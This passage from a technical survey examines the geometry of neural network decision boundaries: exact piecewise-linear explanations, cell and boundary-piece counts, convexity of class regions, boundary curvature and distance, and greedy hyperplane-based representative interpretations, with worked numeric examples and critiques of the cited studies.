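Chu and colleagues turned this algebra into an explanation method, OpenBox, in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. OpenBox runs the training inputs through the network and records their patterns. For each new pattern, it computes the linear classifier for that cell and the inequalities that define the cell, then discards any redundant inequalities. The classifier's weights explain how the network classifies inputs inside the cell, and the weights in the remaining inequalities explain why an input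 belongs to that cell.

Chu and colleagues say an explanation should be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. OpenBox is exact by construction. It is consistent within a cell, since all inputs there share one linear classifier, but not necessarily between cells.

Their demonstration uses 20,000 points from a four-sided region of the plane, 6,961 in one class and 13,039 in the other. They trained a network with 22 hidden units, which classified 99.9% of the points correctly. Of the 2²² (about four million) possible patterns, only 266 occurred. When they coloured the points by pattern, each colour filled a convex patch. A straight line ran through each patch that contained both classes, and together these lines formed the network's entire boundary. The algebra already guarantees this result, so the picture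 illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, but it does show that a few of the patches can be enough to draw the boundary.

The method is harder to judge on pictures. Chu and colleagues trained small networks with ten hidden units to tell ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers in 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. For boots and bags, the weights highlighted the ankle, the heel and the upper left corner of the bag. For coats and pullovers, the weights were cluttered, so Chu and colleagues trained further networks with non-negative weights, many of which were pushed towards zero during training. These weights highlighted the collar and breast of the coat and the shoulder of the pullover. Accuracy on new images hardly changed, from 0.868 to 0.867. But the clearer weights do not explain the original network's decisions.

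These constrained networks were also almost linear. For boots and bags, one cell held 7,988 of the 8,000 training images, a second held nine boots and a third held three bags. For coats and pullovers, the largest cell held 7,874 of 8,000. Chu and colleagues call this "divide and conquer", meaning that the network sets aside a few awkward images so that a linear classifier can separate the rest. The results for coats and pullovers don't support this explanation very well. The largest cell's linear classifier was right on 89.4% of the images there, which is 88% of all 8,000 even if it got every other image wrong. Logistic regression reached only 84.7%. Setting aside 1.6% of the images cannot explain a gap of more than three points, so the network seems to have found a better linear classifier than logistic regression did.

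Consistency was more limited. Chu and colleagues compared the explanation of each sampled image with that of its nearest neighbour among the images. The two explanations were identical for only about half of the images, even in networks this small.

### How many cells, and how many pieces

A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns. Most never occur, but the number that do still grows quickly. Gaines and Bi listed every cell of small trained networks. Networks with four inputs and one layer of 16 units had 2,517 cells. Those with four such layers had about 624,000 on average, and adding a fifth input raised this to about five million. They stopped the search after eight million cells for two networks with 128 units. Both networks were tiny by current standards, with one predicting house prices from eight numbers and the other working on photographs summarized as ten numbers each.

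Gaines and Bi prove that a cell has on average at most twice as many neighbours as there are numbers in the input, however large the network is. In the networks with five million cells, the average was 9.8, and they estimate that about 71 crossings were enough to get from any cell to any other. Exploring the cells around one input is therefore more practical than listing every cell. For a 784-pixel image, though, the limit on the average is still 1,568 neighbours.

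Most cells contain no boundary, so counting cells makes the boundary seem more complicated than it is. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, count the pieces of the boundary instead. They use the fact that any ReLU network's output is the difference between two convex functions, each the maximum of several linear functions. In the two-unit network, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is the largest of 0, x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and the boundary is where this maximum equals 1. The last three can each equal 1 while being the largest, and each gives one piece of the boundary.

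In an example with two input numbers and 300 training points per class, ordinary training produced a boundary with 491 pieces and a test accuracy of 99.65%. Adversarial training, which also trains the network on inputs altered to fool it, produced 254 pieces and an accuracy of 100%. During training, the number of boundary pieces was largely unrelated to the total number of linear pieces in the network. So a network with an enormous number of linear pieces might have a boundary simple enough to explain, but these experiments are too small to show that large image networks do. The count also doesn't account for the size of each piece, which Piwek and colleagues acknowledge may be an oversimplification.

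*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) uses the same kind of decomposition to compute heat maps, but doesn't extract pieces of the boundary. It splits trained image networks into two convex halves with no negative weights, without changing the output. The heat maps computed from these halves compare well with others on several benchmarks. However, adding the same convex function to both halves leaves their difference unchanged, so the network's answers don't determine either half. This weakness is similar to the one in explanations of single scores.

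### Extracting only the pieces that matter

We can avoid listing every cell by looking only at a flat slice through the input space, such as the plane through three images. SplineCam computes all the cells and the exact boundary within such a slice. SplineCam took about seven minutes to find 1,000 cells for VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters. The slice shows where the boundary runs between those images, but almost all of the boundary lies outside it. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) still lists an efficient extension to slices of more than two dimensions as future work.

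*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that divides the input space only where a question requires it. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit on the output in each region and splits the region only if these limits don't answer the question. Suppose we want to find the two-unit network's boundary. Wherever x₁ is greater than 2, the margin is at least 1 whether unit 2 is on or off, so there is no boundary there and the method doesn't need to split the region by the state of unit 2. If the search runs out of time, the limits found so far are still valid. However, Duan and colleagues tested only a small prototype, and a boundary that passes through many cells would still require many splits.

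Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, start from an input and a foil. If the foil's class occurs in the input's cell, the explanation is the inequality between the two classes' scores there. If not, the algorithm switches one unit in the pattern, then two, and so on, until it reaches a cell where the foil's class occurs. It then reports the constraints on which the two cells differ.

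When the search is applied to (−1, −1) in the two-unit network, with A as the foil, it can stop after switching unit 1 on. The reported difference is that x₁ is not positive, which is true but doesn't separate B from A, because the point (0.5, −1) has a positive x₁ and is still a B. A better answer would be the piece of boundary in the new cell, x₁ = 1. The search also measures distance by the number of switched units, so the cell it finds may not contain the nearest input of the other class.

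In the worst case, this search visits every cell. Even when it stops early, each constraint gives a weight to every input number, and Woods and colleagues concede that such explanations are "arguably not very satisfying". They have in mind controllers with few inputs, where a user could reasonably read a handful of inequalities. An exact list of pixel weights for an image has to be displayed as a picture before anyone can understand it.

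Finding the nearest point on the boundary has the same problem. Within one cell, it is a simple projection onto a flat piece. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the difficulty comes from the number of relevant cells and the way their pieces join.

### Recovering a piece without the weights

OpenBox needs the network's weights, which companies usually keep secret. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019) show in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* that the predicted probabilities are enough to recover the linear classifier around an input. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. Inside a cell, it equals a weighted sum of the d input numbers plus a constant, so there are d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant.

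The OpenAPI method queries the model at the input and at d + 1 random points in a small cube around it. This gives d + 2 equations, one more than there are unknowns. If all the points lie in the same cell, the equations have a common solution, and it is exact. If some lie in a cell with a different linear function, then with probability one the equations have no common solution. In that case, the method halves the cube and tries again.

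For example, take the input (2, −0.5) in the two-unit network and query three more points.

| Point | Margin from the probabilities |
|---|---|
| (2, −0.5) | 1 |
| (2.5, −0.5) | 1.5 |
| (2, −0.9) | 1 |
| (1.6, 0.4) | 1 |

The first three rows give the margin x₁ − 1, which predicts 0.6 for the last point instead of 1, so the points can't all be in one cell. After one halving, the second number stays between −1 and 0 for every point, and the equations are consistent.

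In experiments on images of clothes and digits, OpenAPI always finished in fewer than 20 rounds. Each round takes 785 new queries for a 784-pixel image. The method requires an exactly piecewise linear model and precise probabilities, since rounding would make the equations inconsistent even inside one cell. It also returns a hyperplane without the shape of the cell, so the user cannot tell whether the hyperplane passes through the cell and is part of the boundary there, or misses the cell and may be as misleading as the extended line at (−1, 1.5).

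### Tiny cells and the polytope lens

A cell that contains a single image gives an exact explanation of that image but reveals almost nothing about the boundary in general. This can easily be the usual case when a network has millions of cells and the training set has tens of thousands of images. Lam and colleagues address this by keeping only a few of the flat cuts, so that one region covers many images. Another remedy is to group cells that behave alike.

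Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, propose such groups as basic units for describing what networks compute. They point out that multiplying all the values at one layer by the same number can switch later units on or off. In one of their examples, this scaling changed the prediction for a photograph of a cougar to "cheetah". They see this as a problem for the many researchers who describe networks by directions in feature space, because that approach assumes a direction keeps its meaning at any strength. Within a single polytope, however, the rest of the network is linear. Neighbouring polytopes differ by only one unit, so their linear functions should usually be similar. That is plausible in a large network, but in the two-unit network, switching off one unit removes half of the explanation.

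Every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence is no evidence that they help us understand a trained network. Black and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing trained and untrained versions of InceptionV1, an image network. For pairs of images, they counted the units that differed in state between the two and divided by the distance between the images' activations. This measures how densely the edges of polytopes are packed between the images. In the trained network, the edges were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the gap widened towards the output. The untrained network did not show this pattern. Training therefore affects where polytopes lie, but the difference was small, and the prediction doesn't necessarily change at these edges, where units switch state.

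Black and colleagues' other results were mixed. When they grouped words by the on/off patterns the words produced in GPT-2, a language model, many groups had a clear common meaning. But most directions they extracted from the same model also had a single meaning, which weakens the case for replacing directions. They also predicted that scaling an image's activation up or down would change its class where polytope edges were dense. Instead, the edges were densest about halfway between the activation and zero, while many class changes happened further out, where edges were sparse. They say they are not sure the gains are worth the added complexity.

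### Smooth units and attention

Many current networks use smooth units such as GELU, which don't switch sharply between on and off. Gaines and Bi state that their results have no immediate implications for such networks, and Chu and colleagues left smooth units to future work. Black and colleagues suggest "soft" polytopes, which have gradual edges.

Replacing ReLU(x) in the two-unit network with the smooth function ln(1 + e^(10x))/10, which is nearly the same except close to zero, rounds off the boundary's corners. The boundary still runs almost along the three old pieces, but it passes through (0, 0.93) instead of (0, 1). The flat pieces are now only approximations, accurate far from the edges of the cells and less accurate near them. In a network with millions of small cells, most inputs may be near an edge.

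Attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input, multiplies one quantity computed from the input by another, so the result isn't piecewise linear even if every unit is a ReLU. Transformers also rescale the activations going into most layers, which involves dividing by another quantity computed from the input. Exact pieces are still available from any layer followed only by linear steps and ReLU units, but in many transformers that leaves only the final step.

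## How curved the boundaries are and how convex the class regions

A boundary made of millions of flat pieces can still be close to a simple shape, just as a polygon with a thousand sides can be close to a circle. If the pieces between huskies and malamutes nearly line up, one hyperplane describes them well enough. If they don't, one convex region may still contain most huskies. Whether either description is accurate depends on the network, and even more on the space in which we draw the hyperplane or region.

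If every class region were convex, every boundary would be flat, because some hyperplane separates any two convex regions that do not overlap, and any boundary they share lies in that hyperplane. If only one region is convex, its boundary can curve, as the edge of a disc does.

### Exact convexity in the last feature space

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, give a textbook proof that class regions are exactly convex in the last feature space when only a linear step separates it from the scores. Let the score of class k at a point z of this space be a_k(z) = w_k·z + b_k. Take two points u and v where A has the highest score. Every point on the segment between them has the form p = tu + (1 − t)v, with t between 0 and 1. Because the scores are linear, every other class k satisfies

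a_A(p) − a_k(p) = t[a_A(u) − a_k(u)] + (1 − t)[a_A(v) − a_k(v)].

Both brackets are positive, and t and 1 − t are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the result is positive. So A also has the highest score at p. Softmax doesn't change this because it keeps the scores in the same order.

The proof fails if there is a nonlinear step between the space and the scores. In the two-unit network, the inputs (3, −3) and (−3, 3) belong to A, but their midpoint, (0, 0), belongs to B. The units map those two inputs to (3, 0) and (0, 3). At the midpoint of these outputs, (1.5, 1.5), the margin is 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2, so the class is still A. Linear steps don't cause this problem, because the set of inputs that a linear step maps into a convex region is also convex.

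The theorem holds for any weights, including random ones, so it is not evidence of what a network has learned. It also doesn't guarantee that real inputs fill the region. If a network classifies two images as huskies, it also classifies the average of their features as a husky, but there may be no photograph that produces that average.

### Approximate convexity in earlier layers

Tětková and colleagues devised two scores to measure how convex class regions are in layers where nothing guarantees convexity. For the Euclidean score, they take two inputs that the network assigns to the same class and place ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their activations. They then run each point through the remaining layers and record the share that end up in that class.

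The graph score allows for data that lie on a curved surface, where a straight line between two inputs would pass through regions that no input maps to. It links each input to its ten nearest neighbours in the layer, finds the shortest route along these links between two inputs of the same class, and records the share of intermediate inputs that belong to that class. Pairs of inputs with no route between them score zero.

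The experiments covered five kinds of data. The researchers first pretrained each network on unlabelled data using self-supervision, for example by having it fill in hidden parts of the input. To get predictions, they then either trained a linear last layer with the rest of the network frozen, or fine-tuned the network by continuing to train most or all of it on labelled examples.

| Data | Classes | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
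|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 46.8% | 83.6% |
| Wrist movements | 4 levels of activity | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 topics | 60% | 69% |
| Blood cells | 8 types | 85.3% | 93.5% |

If classes were assigned at random, the graph score would be about one divided by the number of classes. Every measured score was significantly higher. The scores generally rose towards the last layer, and fine-tuning generally raised them further. In the pretrained text network, however, the graph score stayed roughly constant across layers, while the Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half.

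The average score can be high even if many lines leave the region in the middle, because points near either end of a line usually keep the class of the input beside them. In the movement network, the Euclidean score was already about 80% at the first layer measured, before fine-tuning. The 100% score in the last layer follows from the theorem, so the better evidence that training shapes the regions is the difference fine-tuning makes in earlier layers.

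The graph score often stayed well below 100% even in the last layer, where the regions are certainly convex. A convex region can contain two separate clusters of inputs, and the shortest path between them in the graph may run through another class or not exist. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.57, so a class can score high on one and low on the other.

Tětková and colleagues also asked whether classes with more convex regions before fine-tuning are easier to learn. They describe a strong association between convexity and the share of a class's examples that the fine-tuned network recognised, but the correlations were 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score, so convexity accounts for about 5% of the variation between classes. The study later appeared in *Nature Communications*. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, Jensen (2025) quotes its leader, Lars Kai Hansen, as suggesting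 that convexity may be a fundamental property that emerges as machines learn. In a follow-up, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that convexity in vision transformers correlates with how well the networks match human behaviour. These correlations do not show that convexity makes a class easier to learn or a network more human-like.

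### How far away the boundary is

In the input space, the boundary of an ordinary image network lies very close to almost every image. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that would alter the prediction, then for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. Finding the exact shortest change is infeasible for deep networks, so the distances they found are upper limits on the true distances.

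The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks after shifts of various lengths in the first and tenth directions. One had ordinary training and the other adversarial training.

| Length of shift | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
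| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A shift of length 0.25, spread evenly over all of them, changes each by about one of a screen's 256 brightness levels. A shift of this length is enough to make the ordinary network misclassify nearly every image, and shifting in the tenth direction usually works as well as shifting in the first.

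Paiton and colleagues found 50 perpendicular directions that led to a boundary for every image, so at least some of the boundaries must bend or consist of several pieces. If a single hyperplane separated an image from another class, only one of the perpendicular directions would lead to it, and the others would run parallel to it. With one flat boundary for each of the nine other classes, an exact search could find at most nine such directions.

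They also measured the distance to the boundary in random directions within the space spanned by these changes. This distance grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions, which counts against the idea that the boundary comes close to an image only in an isolated spike. However, they left out directions in which the boundary lay beyond the range of possible pixel values. These made up as much as 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one, so the averages probably make the boundary look closer than it is.

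### How much the boundary bends

Curvature measures how quickly a boundary departs from its tangent hyperplane, the flat surface that touches it at a point. A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R. If the curvature is κ, the gap between the boundary and the hyperplane is about κd²/2 at a distance d from that point. With a curvature of 0.5, for example, the gap is 0.0025 at a distance of 0.1 but 0.25 at a distance of 1. Whether a boundary counts as flat or curved therefore depends on the distance considered.

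In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along it. They are computed from the second derivatives of the margin along the boundary, divided by the length of the margin's gradient. Multiplying the margin by a positive function q changes both by the same factor, so the curvatures don't depend on confidence. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero inside every cell and the boundary bends only at the edges between cells, so the formula would give zero almost everywhere. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with ELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, for this part of the work.

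At every boundary point examined, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others, like a saddle. Neither class's region is convex near such a point, because a short straight line between two points in either region can pass through the other. The boundary was flatter between two test images than between a test image and a version of it altered to fool the network. It also bent more in the directions where it came closest to an image than in random directions, which fits the earlier finding by Fawzi and colleagues that boundaries near images are flat in most directions. Checking only random directions would therefore make the boundary look flatter than it is in the directions where the network is easiest to fool.

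Adversarial training flattened the boundary and moved it farther away, and both effects were much larger than the differences between architectures. A hyperplane is therefore a better local summary of an adversarially trained network than of an ordinary one. This may partly explain why Herdt and Otero Baguer's hyperplanes worked better on such a network, though theirs were in a hidden layer. Adversarial training also tended to increase the number of classes near an image, so an explanation of that image may need more foils. The curvature results come from 50 images and ten directions per image, with a smaller check on a second architecture. Most large networks have never been examined this way.

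### Lines from one image to another

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) followed a network's output along straight lines. The network told ships from planes with 84% accuracy, and its input was 200 numbers summarising each image rather than the pixels themselves. Some lines between two images crossed the boundary several times, which could not happen if the boundary were one hyperplane. But Yousefzadeh and O'Leary picked these cases by hand, and most lines between a ship and a plane crossed only once.

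They also drew a straight line between every pair of correctly classified ships in the test set, and 89% of these lines stayed entirely within the ship region. This is a stricter test than the Euclidean score, which gives partial credit to a line that leaves the region and returns. The other 11% show that the region is not convex. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that a chain of lines within the region connected each pair of ships, and they conclude that the region is star-shaped. A star-shaped region must contain one point that can be joined to every other point by a straight line within the region. The chains show only that all these ships lie in one connected region, as Fawzi and colleagues had reported for other networks.

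Some of their other evidence for curved boundaries is weaker. They estimated an image's distance to the boundary by dividing one class's lead over the other by the gradient of that lead, which treats the lead as linear, and found that this could underestimate the true distance by a factor of 20 or more. But a flat boundary can produce such errors too. If the lead is x³, the boundary is the flat surface x = 0, yet at x = 1 the estimate is 1/3 instead of 1. The errors show only that the outputs are curved. The lines they drew between pairs of boundary points are more convincing evidence. If the boundary were flat, the two classes would be tied all along such a line, and in their examples they were not.

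Most lines between ship images stay in the region even though the boundary passes very close to each image, because the two tests measure different directions. A line between two ships follows differences that occur among real ships, while the search for the nearest boundary finds the direction in which the boundary is closest. A region can contain nearly all the lines between its members and still be extremely thin in other directions. Even a convex region in the input space might hold many images of one class and leave almost no room around them.

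### The size of the boundary

A crumpled boundary has a larger surface than a smooth one that separates the same classes. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) use this in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* to measure complexity without calculating curvature. In the plane, the points within a small distance ε of a line of length L fill a strip with an area of about 2εL. The same holds in higher dimensions, so the share of random points that lie within ε of the boundary is roughly proportional to the boundary's size, which they call its volume. To check whether a point is that close, they try to change the classifier's prediction by moving the point a single step of length ε. The step sometimes misses a nearby boundary, so the method gives a lower limit on the share of points within ε.

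They measured the volume in small cubes around training images and around boundary points on the lines between images of different classes. For each setting, they trained ten small networks to classify handwritten digits, clothes or CIFAR-10 images. The networks differed in their rate of dropout, which is the random removal of units during training to prevent overfitting.

In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, the volume near training images was lowest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, while the volume between classes generally rose with dropout. In networks without such filters, the pattern depended on the data and the training procedure. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that volume is inversely proportional to accuracy in convolutional networks, but this is too strong because the volume between classes often rose along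 with accuracy.

A low volume near the training images also doesn't mean that the boundary is flat. The boundary may have moved away from the images, as it does under adversarial training, and be just as crumpled there. The measure can be used to compare versions of one network, but on its own it doesn't justify replacing the boundary with a hyperplane.

### From pixels to features

The contrast between the two spaces is clearest when the same network is measured in both. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) does this with a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The network's last feature space has 64 dimensions. The boundaries there are flat, so the exact distance to the nearest one is easy to calculate.

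For the first test image, a cat, the nearest boundary in feature space was with the class "bird", at a distance of 2.546. The classifier therefore labels every point in the ball of that radius around the image as a cat, and this ball contained the features of 437 training images and 69 other test images. The balls around other images contained 297 images on average, though about half contained none. In pixel space, by contrast, the boundary is usually so close that the change needed to cross it is hard to see.

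Yousefzadeh also compared each test image with the convex hull of the training images, the smallest convex set containing them. In the feature space, 78.3% of test images were closer to the hull than to any boundary, and moving them to the nearest point of the hull did not affect accuracy. The same move in pixel space reduced accuracy from over 90% to 33%. Mixing the features of training images therefore preserves far more of the information the network uses than mixing their pixels does.

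The layers in between cause this difference by stretching some directions far more than others. When Yousefzadeh moved in a straight line between two cat images in pixel space, the path through the feature space was strongly curved. In another case, an adversarial change too small to notice reduced an image's distance to the nearest boundary in the feature space from 2.494 to 0.0001. Yousefzadeh proposes detecting adversarial images by their closeness to a boundary. This worked on every test image, but an attack that stops as soon as the prediction changes must end up next to the boundary in both spaces. An attack that continued further past the boundary would be harder to detect.

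### Which summary fits which space

In the last feature space, the boundary between two classes is exactly flat and the class regions are exactly convex, but what the features mean is an open question. In earlier layers, treating a class region as convex is an approximation that tends to improve towards the output. An experimenter can test it by taking points between examples and running them through the rest of the network. In the input space, a hyperplane can describe the boundary around one point, and over a longer distance if the network had adversarial training. The measurements there do not support using one hyperplane for the whole boundary or treating a whole class region as convex, although a smaller convex region inside it may still contain many examples.

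Designers can also force a region to be convex in the input space. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. The inputs where such a function is below a fixed value form a convex region. A ReLU network computes a convex function of its input if all the weights after the first layer are non-negative. The two-unit network is an example, and only its region for B is convex. The two regions cannot both be convex if the boundary bends, because two convex regions that fill the space can only meet in a hyperplane.

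### Boundaries of language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice of token is a classification with the whole vocabulary as classes. The last step is usually linear, so the region for each next token is exactly convex in the last feature space. But people usually care about whole answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, far too many to compare. *Decision Potential Surface* therefore samples a limited number of answers to each input and measures how clearly the model ranks one above another. The boundary is where neither ranks higher.

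Curvature is harder to carry over to text, because we can draw a straight line between two pictures, but for sentences we can only draw one between the numbers that the model computes from them. Tětková and colleagues measured convexity this way for the newsgroup posts, using the language model RoBERTa, but their classes were 20 topics, and the regions of whole generated answers may have quite different shapes.

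## Summarising many predictions with one convex region

Even when no convex region holds a whole class, one that holds part of it can be a useful explanation. If ten hyperplanes enclose 2,000 pictures of dogs and hardly any pictures of cats, they account for 2,000 predictions at once.

Lam and colleagues search for a region of this kind around one image, the input, and call the result a representative interpretation.

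### Sampling the hyperplanes

The method applies to convolutional networks with ReLU or other piecewise linear units, and it treats them as two parts. The convolutional layers turn an image into a feature map, a stack of small grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly some pattern appears at each position. The fully connected layers then turn the feature map into scores. All the hyperplanes lie in the space of feature maps, so they describe how the fully connected layers use the features, not how the convolutional layers compute them.

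The method also needs a few thousand reference images to measure coverage. It uses only the classes the network assigns to these images and ignores their true labels.

Ideally, the method would choose from all the flat pieces of the boundary, but there are too many to list, so it takes a sample. For a reference image with feature map t₀, it computes the difference Δ between the highest and second-highest scores, and the gradient W of that difference. Inside the cell that contains t₀, the difference is a linear function of the feature map t:

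Δ(t) = W·t + b, with b = Δ(t₀) − W·t₀.

The sampled hyperplane is the set of points where this function is zero. For example, with two features, if t₀ = (2, 1), Δ(t₀) = 3 and W = (1, 2), then b = 3 − 4 = −1 and the hyperplane is the line t₁ + 2t₂ = 1. Lam and colleagues sample 50 hyperplanes this way.

### The greedy rule

Each hyperplane cuts the space in two, and the method keeps the half that contains the input. Any selection of hyperplanes therefore encloses the input in a convex region. With few hyperplanes, the region is large and may contain both dogs and cats. Adding more hyperplanes removes cats but usually also removes some dogs. The objective is to cover as many reference images as possible without including any image that the network assigns to another class.

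A sample of 50 hyperplanes may be unable to meet that condition. If a cat lies on the input's side of every sampled hyperplane, no selection can exclude it. Lam and colleagues count such images and use that number as the tolerance for wrongly covered images, which is the lowest value any selection can reach.

Fifty hyperplanes have about 10¹⁵ possible selections, and the problem is NP-hard, so the method selects hyperplanes greedily. At each step, it takes the number of same-class images each unused hyperplane would remove and divides it by the number of other-class images that hyperplane would remove. It adds the hyperplane with the lowest ratio, and stops when the number of other-class images in the region is down to the tolerance. The published formula counts removed images of both kinds in the numerator, but this adds 1 to every ratio and doesn't affect the choice.

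Suppose the reference images are ten dogs and six cats, dog 1 is the input, and the sample contains four hyperplanes.

| Hyperplane | Dogs removed at the start | Cats removed at the start | Ratio | Removed after adding P | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 | – | – |
| Q | 8, 9, 10 | 3, 4 | 3/2 = 1.5 | dogs 8, 9; cat 4 | 2 |
| R | 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | dogs 7, 8; cats 4, 5 | 1 |
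| S | 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 3/1 = 3 | dogs 5, 6, 7; cat 5 | 3 |

None of the four removes cat 6, so the tolerance is 1. P has the lowest ratio, so the method adds it first, which leaves nine dogs and three cats (4, 5 and 6). The method then recounts what each of the others would remove, because P has already removed some of those images. R now has the lowest ratio. Adding it leaves dogs 1 to 6, dog 9 and cat 6, and the search stops with a coverage of seven dogs.

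The best answer was R alone, which removes the same five cats and keeps eight dogs. Once R is in the selection, P's only effect is to lose dog 10, but the greedy rule never drops a hyperplane it has already selected.

The recount illustrates submodularity, or diminishing returns. Q would remove three dogs at the start but only two after P. In general, a hyperplane never removes more images from a smaller region than from a larger one that contains it. This holds for both the same-class images lost (the cost) and the other-class images excluded (the benefit). The task is therefore a "submodular cost submodular cover" problem, for which greedy selection is a standard approach.

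### Turning the region into pictures

A list of hyperplanes in the space of feature maps is hard for a viewer to interpret, so the method draws each one as a heat map, much as Grad-CAM does for a score. It averages the entries of W within each channel to get one weight per channel. It then multiplies each channel of the image's feature map by its weight, adds up the results, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The final heat map is the average of the heat maps for all the region's hyperplanes. All images in the region share the same hyperplanes and therefore the same channel weights.

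Averaging within a channel discards information about position. Suppose W is +1 throughout the upper half of a channel and −1 throughout the lower half. The pattern's position then affects which side of the hyperplane the image is on, but the channel's average weight is zero, so the pattern vanishes from the heat map.

The method also ranks the covered images by their similarity to the input. For each hyperplane, it computes W·t for the input and for the covered image and takes the absolute difference. The distance between the two images is the sum of these differences, so features that no hyperplane uses don't count. For example, suppose the hyperplanes have W = (1, 0, 0) and W = (0, 1, 0), and the input is at (3, 2, 0). An image at (3, 1, 9) is at a distance of 1 and an image at (1, 2, 0) is at a distance of 2, although the first is much further away in Euclidean distance.

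For a portrait that a network classified as female, the four most similar images according to the region were all of adult women, and the heat maps consistently marked the eyes and eyebrows. Ordinary distance between feature maps ranked a baby fourth. Another network, which separates food from everything else, classified a picture of people outdoors as "non-food". The most similar images according to the region all showed people, while ordinary distance found landscapes. Lam and colleagues conclude that human bodies were the common reason for the prediction. The examples are equally compatible with a network that uses both people and scenery, and distinguishing the two explanations would require removing either the people or the scenery from the pictures.

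### Hyperplanes that are not boundaries

A sampled hyperplane is exactly a piece of the network's boundary only if it passes through the cell from which the method computed it. Lam and colleagues omit this condition when they say that every sampled hyperplane is such a piece. Duan and colleagues prove that the boundary between two classes consists of the parts of these hyperplanes that lie inside their own cells.

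Suppose there is only one feature, t, and the margin between A and B is t − 1 up to t = 2 and 0.2t + 0.6 beyond that. The actual boundary is at t = 1. For an image at t = 3, the gradient is 0.2, and setting 0.2t + 0.6 to zero gives a computed boundary at t = −3. The network's margin there is −4, so the point is deep inside B's region. If the margin beyond t = 2 were 3t − 5 instead, the computed boundary would be at t = 1.67, inside A's region.

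The greedy rule limits how much accuracy the region loses, because it compares every hyperplane with the network's predictions on the reference images. A cut at −3 leaves many Bs in the region, so the rule will tend to select others. But a cut at 1.67 removes every B and loses only the As between 1 and 1.67, so the rule may well select it. The region would then be accurate, but the network's prediction wouldn't change at one of its sides. This matters because the heat maps explain the sides. Lam and colleagues did not measure how many of their hyperplanes miss their cells.

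Having more than two classes creates another difficulty. The method can sample hyperplanes from reference images of any class, and each hyperplane compares the top two classes for its image. A side of the region around a healthy retina may therefore come from the difference in scores between two diseases.

### Searching between two images

*Methods, Systems, and Media for Deep Neural Network Interpretation via Rule Extraction* (Lam, Chu and colleagues, 2022), a patent application filed in October 2020, computes the hyperplanes at the boundary itself. The method starts with a seed, the image to explain, and several contrasting examples that the network assigns to other classes. For each contrasting example, it runs a binary search along the straight line between that example's feature map and the seed's. If the network assigns the midpoint to the seed's class, the search continues in the half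 nearer the contrasting example, and otherwise in the half nearer the seed. It stops at a point that still belongs to the seed's class but where the top two scores are almost equal. The gradient at that point gives the hyperplane.

In the one-feature example, suppose the seed is at t = 3, the contrasting example is at t = −2, and the procedure stops when the margin is below 0.05.

| Midpoint | Margin | Predicted class |
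|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | B |
| 1.75 | 0.75 | A |
| 1.125 | 0.125 | A |
| 0.8125 | −0.1875 | B |
| 0.9688 | −0.0312 | B |
| 1.0469 | 0.0469 | A |

At the last point the gradient is 1 and the hyperplane is t = 1, which is the true boundary, whereas the gradient at the seed would have given t = −3. A cell's edge could still lie between the stopping point and the boundary, but a small enough threshold makes this unlikely. The search also removes most of the influence of the network's confidence, because it takes the gradient almost on the boundary.

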